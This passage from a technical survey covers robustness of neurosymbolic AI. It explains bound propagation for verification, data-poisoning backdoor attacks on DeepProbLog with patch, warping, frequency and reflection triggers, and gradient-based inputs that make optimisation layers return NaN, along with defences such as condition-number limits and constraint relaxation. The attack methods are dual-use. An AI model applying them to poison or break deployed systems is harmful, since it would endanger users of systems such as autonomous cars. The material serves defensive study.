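According to Chen and Zhao, this line of work continued with COLEP (2024), which uses probabilistic circuits for the reasoning. Like KEMLP and CARE, it corrects the predictions of a strong but vulnerable main network. Neural probabilistic circuits derive the class from the attributes alone, without a main network.

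### Passing bounds through the network and the circuit

Smoothing treats the system as a black box. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how far the final probability can move when every pixel changes by up to ε. It joins the network and the compiled circuit that applies the rules into a single chain of calculations, then uses an existing verification program to pass the pixel ranges through the whole chain.

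Finding the exact range of the final probability is NP^#P-hard, even if the range of each symbol's probability is already known. With n symbols, the extreme values occur where every symbol's probability is at one end of its range, so there can be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Each check is a weighted model count, which is itself #P-hard. Compiling the rules in advance makes each check fast, but there may still be exponentially many checks.

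Interval arithmetic gives up exactness to avoid this search. It calculates a lower and an upper bound at each step and never revisits them. One of their examples is a car that must brake for a red light or a car in front, and must always either brake or accelerate. The probability that the car obeys these rules is:

p = (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

Suppose that, for all small changes to the image, "car in front" stays between 0.1 and 0.2, "red light" between 0.1 and 0.3, "accelerate" between 0.6 and 0.8, and "brake" between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower bound is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.536, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so no such change can make the system count the rules as broken.

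The bound is below the true minimum of 0.648 because it combines the lowest value of "accelerate" with the lowest value of "brake", even though the two must add up to 1. Interval arithmetic can therefore fail to certify a safe image, but any image it does certify is safe.

Manginas and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with a method that uses an optimisation solver to find exact bounds for the circuit. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, both certified 90.6% of two-digit sums. For five digits, interval arithmetic lost little precision, certifying 76.7% of sums compared with 78.3% for the exact method. It was also much faster. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact method couldn't verify a single five-digit sum in 72 hours. Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, took 314 seconds per image to check the digit reader alone.

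These percentages follow the same pattern as the Scallop results. They are close to what we would expect if about 95% of single digits were certifiable and a sum were certifiable only when all its digits were. Sums of more digits are harder to certify, and the rule of addition does not offset this.

Manginas and colleagues also tested the driving rules on frames from dashboard cameras, with two six-layer networks. They trained the networks on four fifths of 3,143 frames and tried to certify the rest, about 630. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame:

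| Largest change per pixel | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. All the changes in the table are smaller than that, so the guarantees don't yet cover a change of even one step. The zero in the last row may be due to loose bounds, so it doesn't mean that attacks of that size would succeed. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow guarantees for substantially larger changes, but they leave this to future work.

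## Which attacks do the rules stop, and how can the solver itself be made to fail?

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a network's training data, usually so that a trigger in the input produces one particular answer. The rules may make that answer impossible. Other attacks target the solver, which can fail when the network gives it a problem it can't solve.

### Planting a backdoor in DeepProbLog

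In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with plain networks that had an ordinary output layer instead of a logic program. Both used the same kind of image encoder (the part that processes the picture) and the same training data. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to an answer.

The imagined attacker is a dishonest data supplier who adds a trigger to 10% of the training images and changes their labels, but can't alter the rules or the training procedure. Each of the four attacks used a different trigger: a small patch, a slight warping of the whole image, a faint change to its frequencies, or a reflection blended into it.

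Two of the four tasks were addition and multiplication, where the system received one digit as a picture and the other as a plain number that the attacker couldn't change. In the third, the system had to name the garment in a picture. It also received the name of a second item, and the rules allowed only garments for the same season as that item and a different part of the body. In the fourth, the system read 21 true-or-false symbols from a simulated traffic scene, and the rules turned them into driving actions.

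On the arithmetic tasks, the poisoned DeepProbLog models still got 98% to 99% of ordinary test images right.

### How many inputs can one symbol redirect?

The attacker controls the picture but not the rest of the input, which Corallo and colleagues call the context. They define the reachability of a target answer as:

reachability(target) = the largest value, over all symbols z, of the share of inputs whose context c gives rule(z, c) = target

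Suppose the program multiplies two digits and the attacker wants the answer 24. If the trigger makes the encoder read any digit carrying it as a 6, the program returns 24 only when the other digit is 4, which is about a tenth of the time. No other reading does better, so reachability is about 10%. For a target of 0, reachability is 100%, because the trigger can make the encoder read a 0, and the product is then 0 whatever the other digit is. For a target of 13, reachability is zero, because no two digits have that product.

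Reachability limits the attack success rate, which here means the share of correctly answered inputs whose answer changes to the target when the attacker adds the trigger. The table gives averages for the patch, warping and reflection attacks.

| Target product | Reachability | Attack success, DeepProbLog | Attack success, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 4.7% | 87.4% |
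| 13 | 0% | 0% | 79.4% |
| 24 | 10.2% | 8.5% | 83.5% |
| 81 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 88.4% |

These averages exclude the frequency attack, which failed against both systems on the arithmetic tasks. If it is included, DeepProbLog's average for a target of 0 is 76.6%, which Corallo and colleagues compare with the reachability of 100%.

The published rates also seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the target, although the stated formula excludes them. The detailed results for a target of 0 list 1,033 inputs whose given digit is 0, so the product is 0 with or without a trigger. This probably explains why the failed frequency attack has a success rate of 19.0% for this target, since 19 of the 100 pairs of digits have a product of 0. Leaving these inputs out would lower the 95.8% in the table only to about 95%.

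The error matters more in addition. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits already add up to 9, so a 10% success rate for that target could mean either that the trigger works as well as the rules allow or that it has no effect. DeepProbLog's success rates for a target of 9 were all close to 10%.

The bound assumes that the trigger always produces the same symbol, but for the target 24 it evidently didn't. The attack succeeded in 13.7% of cases when the given digit was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6 and 14.4% when it was 8. The overall rate was still about 10%, because the encoder doesn't receive the given digit, so its output can't depend on it.

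A simple check on a plain network's answers would protect less. The plain network receives the given digit, so it could learn to answer 24 whenever that digit is 3, 4, 6 or 8. These answers would pass a check for possible products on about 40% of inputs. DeepProbLog's rate is therefore lower partly because its encoder does not receive the given digit.

In the clothing task, the rules permit more. A bag is compatible with every item except another bag, so the patch attack made DeepProbLog answer "bag" for 82% of inputs. For "T-shirt", which is compatible with only four of the ten items, the rate was 59%. The plain network gave the attacker's answer at least 99% of the time for both targets.

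### Dangerous answers that obey the rules

In the driving task, all the symbols come from the picture, so the attacker can influence them all. Reachability is then 100% if at least one combination of symbols produces the target and 0% otherwise. The table gives averages over all four attacks.

| Target action | Attack success, DeepProbLog | Attack success, plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 84.6% | 81.6% |
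| Stop | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| No action | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Forward and stop | 0% | 82.3% |

(The paper's summary gives lower averages for DeepProbLog, such as 68.4% for "forward", but they don't match its detailed results.)

The rules blocked only the contradictory command. An engineer could get the same protection by filtering "forward and stop" out of the plain network's output. The command "forward" is more dangerous, because a trigger could make the car drive through a red light. The rules can't prevent this if the encoder classifies the light as green and the road as clear.

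Corallo and colleagues also tested attacks that succeed if they produce any wrong answer. They changed each poisoned label to the next one in the list, so a sum of 13 became 14. DeepProbLog can fit such labels and still obey the rule of addition if it classifies a 5 with the trigger as a 6. The table again leaves out the frequency attack.

| Task | Attack success, DeepProbLog | Attack success, plain network |
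|---|---|---|
| Addition | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Multiplication | 21.6% | 84.8% |
| Clothing | 76.1% | 98.5% |
| Driving | 73.4% | 74.0% |

Multiplication is the exception, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to its large number of possible answers, which makes changes that fit the rules harder to find. The choice of poisoned labels probably matters too. Changing the pictured digit can raise the product by exactly 1 only when the other digit is 1, so most of the poisoned labels were impossible under the rules. An attacker who chose possible labels might do much better.

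### The encoder still learns the trigger

The encoder learns the backdoor despite the rules. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal representations, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The cluster appeared earlier in DeepProbLog than in the plain network.

When the attacker's target was "T-shirt", the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time if the second item was trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag. It never succeeded with the other six items, because the rules excluded that answer. The backdoor therefore works almost perfectly whenever the rules permit the attacker's answer, even though its overall success rate is low. If engineers later relaxed the rules or reused the encoder in another system, the trigger could start to work on inputs where it had been harmless.

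The study covers one neurosymbolic system and only single-image tasks, and the attacker changed only the final labels. Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could also poison the symbol labels might get past the rules with false readings that still satisfy them.

### Inputs that leave the solver without an answer

An attacker may be able to do enough harm by making the system fail, without forcing a particular wrong answer. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) looked for inputs that make an optimisation layer return NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. A car's control software might behave unpredictably if it received NaN instead of a speed.

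They studied layers like OptNet's, with equality constraints Az = b in which the network computes the matrix A from the input. The solver fails if A is singular, which for a matrix with no more rows than columns means that one row is a combination of the others. Because computers round numbers, a matrix that is nearly singular can also cause failure. Consider these two equations:

z₁ + z₂ = 2

z₁ + 1.0001z₂ = 2

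The solution is (2, 0). But if the last number changes from 2 to 2.0001, the solution becomes (1, 1), so a tiny error can cause a large change in the answer.

The condition number measures this sensitivity. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretching:

condition number = largest singular value / smallest singular value

Here the singular values are about 2 and 0.00005, so the condition number is about 40,000. If the 1.0001 becomes 1, the smallest singular value is zero and the condition number is infinite. The smallest singular value is the size of the smallest change that would make the matrix singular.

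The attacker in this study has full access to the network and uses its gradients to search for an input that makes A singular. The best of three search methods succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every test. Methods that targeted the condition number more directly were less reliable, partly because rounding kept A from becoming exactly singular. With some manual tuning, Wong and colleagues also found images that made the solver fail but looked similar to the originals.

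The attack works only on networks that compute A from the input. For example, it doesn't apply to a layer that learns one fixed set of rules for ordinary Sudoku, because the matrix A is the same for every puzzle.

The solver can also fail without an attacker. Training changes the matrix A at every step, and an ordinary loss doesn't keep it away from singular matrices. In one version of a speed-planning test, only 12.8% of the undefended training runs succeeded. Wong and colleagues think the zero gradients of the network's ReLU activations raised the risk of dividing by zero. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function made training more stable.

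### Limiting the condition number

Wong and colleagues' defence adds a step between the network and the solver:

1. Compute the singular values of A.
2. Raise any that are below σ_max/B to that value, where σ_max is the largest and B is a limit the designer chooses.
3. Rebuild the matrix and give the result, A′, to the solver.

The condition number of A′ can't exceed B. If the original was already within the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise, Wong and colleagues prove two bounds:

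size of (A′ − A) ≤ σ_max/B

‖z* − z′‖ / ‖z′‖ ≤ (condition number of A)/B

Here z′ is a solution with the new matrix and z* is some solution with the old one. In the example, B = 100 raises the smaller singular value from 0.00005 to about 0.02. The matrix therefore changes by at most about 0.02, but the second bound is 400, so the error could be up to 400 times as large as the answer. The solver actually returns about (1, 1) instead of (2, 0), an error about as large as the answer.

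The defence can also return an answer when the constraints have no solution. Suppose the constraints are z₁ + z₂ = 2 and z₁ + z₂ = 3. With the altered matrix, the solver returns two ordinary-looking numbers that add to 2.5 and break both constraints. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error estimate to the rest of the system, which can then use or reject the answer.

They tested the defence in three domains. The first was a synthetic task of assigning random inputs to bins. The second was Jigsaw Sudoku, a 4 by 4 puzzle with irregular coloured regions, where the network read both the digits and the regions from a picture. In the third, the network read a traffic sign and the solver chose a car's acceleration and target speed. The attacker could alter the picture of the sign but not the car's sensor readings. No attack succeeded against the defended networks for any of the four values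 of B. The table shows how well the networks did on new data without an attack, where lower losses are better.

| Test | No defence | B = 2 | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 by 50 matrix (loss) | 25.0 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| Synthetic, 50 by 50 matrix (loss) | 4.4 | 6.4 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku (cells correct) | 91% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
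| Speed planning (loss) | 7,929 | 6.6 | 83 | 118 | 1,382 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen B does not reduce accuracy and may make training more stable. The evidence for improved accuracy is weak. The bins in the synthetic task were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and the best loss, 3.9, is what a network would get by giving all 50 bins equal probability. On Jigsaw Sudoku, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The loss for undefended speed planning had a standard deviation of 38,565, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the average. Preventing such runs is still useful. The extra step took less time than the solver.

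### When the constraints contradict one another

Limiting the condition number doesn't ensure that the inequalities have a solution. Wong and colleagues found that when there was no solution, qpth, the software written for OptNet, returned numbers that broke the constraints and gave no warning. In the ReLU version of the speed-planning test, 38.6% of outputs broke the constraints, even though these explicitly ruled out negative speeds. That figure is an average over all the models, apparently including the defended ones. An undetected wrong answer can be worse than NaN, which other software can easily recognise. Wong and colleagues recommend that the deployed layer check whether each problem has a solution and report an error if it doesn't.

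Many layers assume that a solution exists, including dQP, from *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024), which can turn any solver for quadratic programmes into a layer. This assumption can fail during training in *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025), where a network picks the whole-number variables and a solver finds the rest. The network may pick values that leave the solver with no solution, so the system uses a relaxed problem, which still gives exact derivatives when the original has a solution.

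Bambade, Schramm and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning*, built a layer called QPLayer that handles contradictions by moving the constraints as little as possible. For constraints Cz ≤ u, it finds the shift s with the smallest sum of squares for which

Cz ≤ u + s

has a solution, and then solves the shifted problem. For example, if a rule requires a car to drive at 60 or faster and another limits it to 30, QPLayer moves each limit by 15 and returns 45. The shift is zero only when the original constraints are compatible, so it also serves as a warning.

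Adding the size of the shift to the training loss teaches the network to produce compatible constraints. In a test on 4 by 4 Sudoku, QPLayer learned constraints compatible with a required condition after about one pass through the training data. A version of the same problem written for OptNet took about 20 times as long per batch and never fully met the condition. Bambade and colleagues have not proved that their gradients are valid in every case.

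The compromise of 45 breaks both speed rules and could cause a crash near an obstacle, so the designer needs a way to choose which rule to relax. *Elastic ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) provides one by letting the designer mark each constraint as fixed or flexible. With the upper limit fixed, the layer would return a speed close to 30. In one simulation, a humanoid robot with two contradictory targets settled halfway between them when both were flexible. When one target was fixed, the robot reached it.

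Papatheodorou and colleagues also tested their solver on five small sets of contradictory constraints, such as two numbers between 0 and 1 that must add up to at least 2.5. Their solver found the closest compromise every time. ProxQP, the solver inside QPLayer, reached its iteration limit on all five, and the commercial solver Gurobi did so on three. These problems were deliberately difficult, and all the robot tests were simulations.

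### Time limits and fallback actions

A solver can also take too long. In a simulated walking task for a four-legged robot, Papatheodorou and colleagues gave each method five hours. Versions built on ProxQP either diverged or ran out of time, while their own method finished within seconds. Its solution was only moderately accurate, and the robot's feet sometimes sank slightly into the ground.

Logic solvers can slow down abruptly after a small change to the problem. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) gives an example from outside solver layers, using an SMT solver to check whether two copies of a digit classifier behaved alike. When the copies differed in one of their 7,960 parameters, the solver finished two of three checks in 30 seconds each. When they differed in two parameters, all three checks reached the 10-minute limit. Finding one satisfying assignment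 was also much faster than proving that none existed. A solver layer could slow down for the same reason when the network's readings contradict the rules, since the solver must then prove that no answer fits. An attacker might try to cause such delays.

A system that must act in real time therefore needs a time limit for the solver and a plan for when the solver exceeds it. A simple plan is to switch to a default action, such as braking, but Wong and colleagues warn that no single default is always safe. On a motorway, for example, the safest action depends on the speed of the car in front and whether the driver needs to change lanes. A separate backup controller could account for these conditions, but it would need its own testing and should not rely on the same image network that caused the solver to fail.
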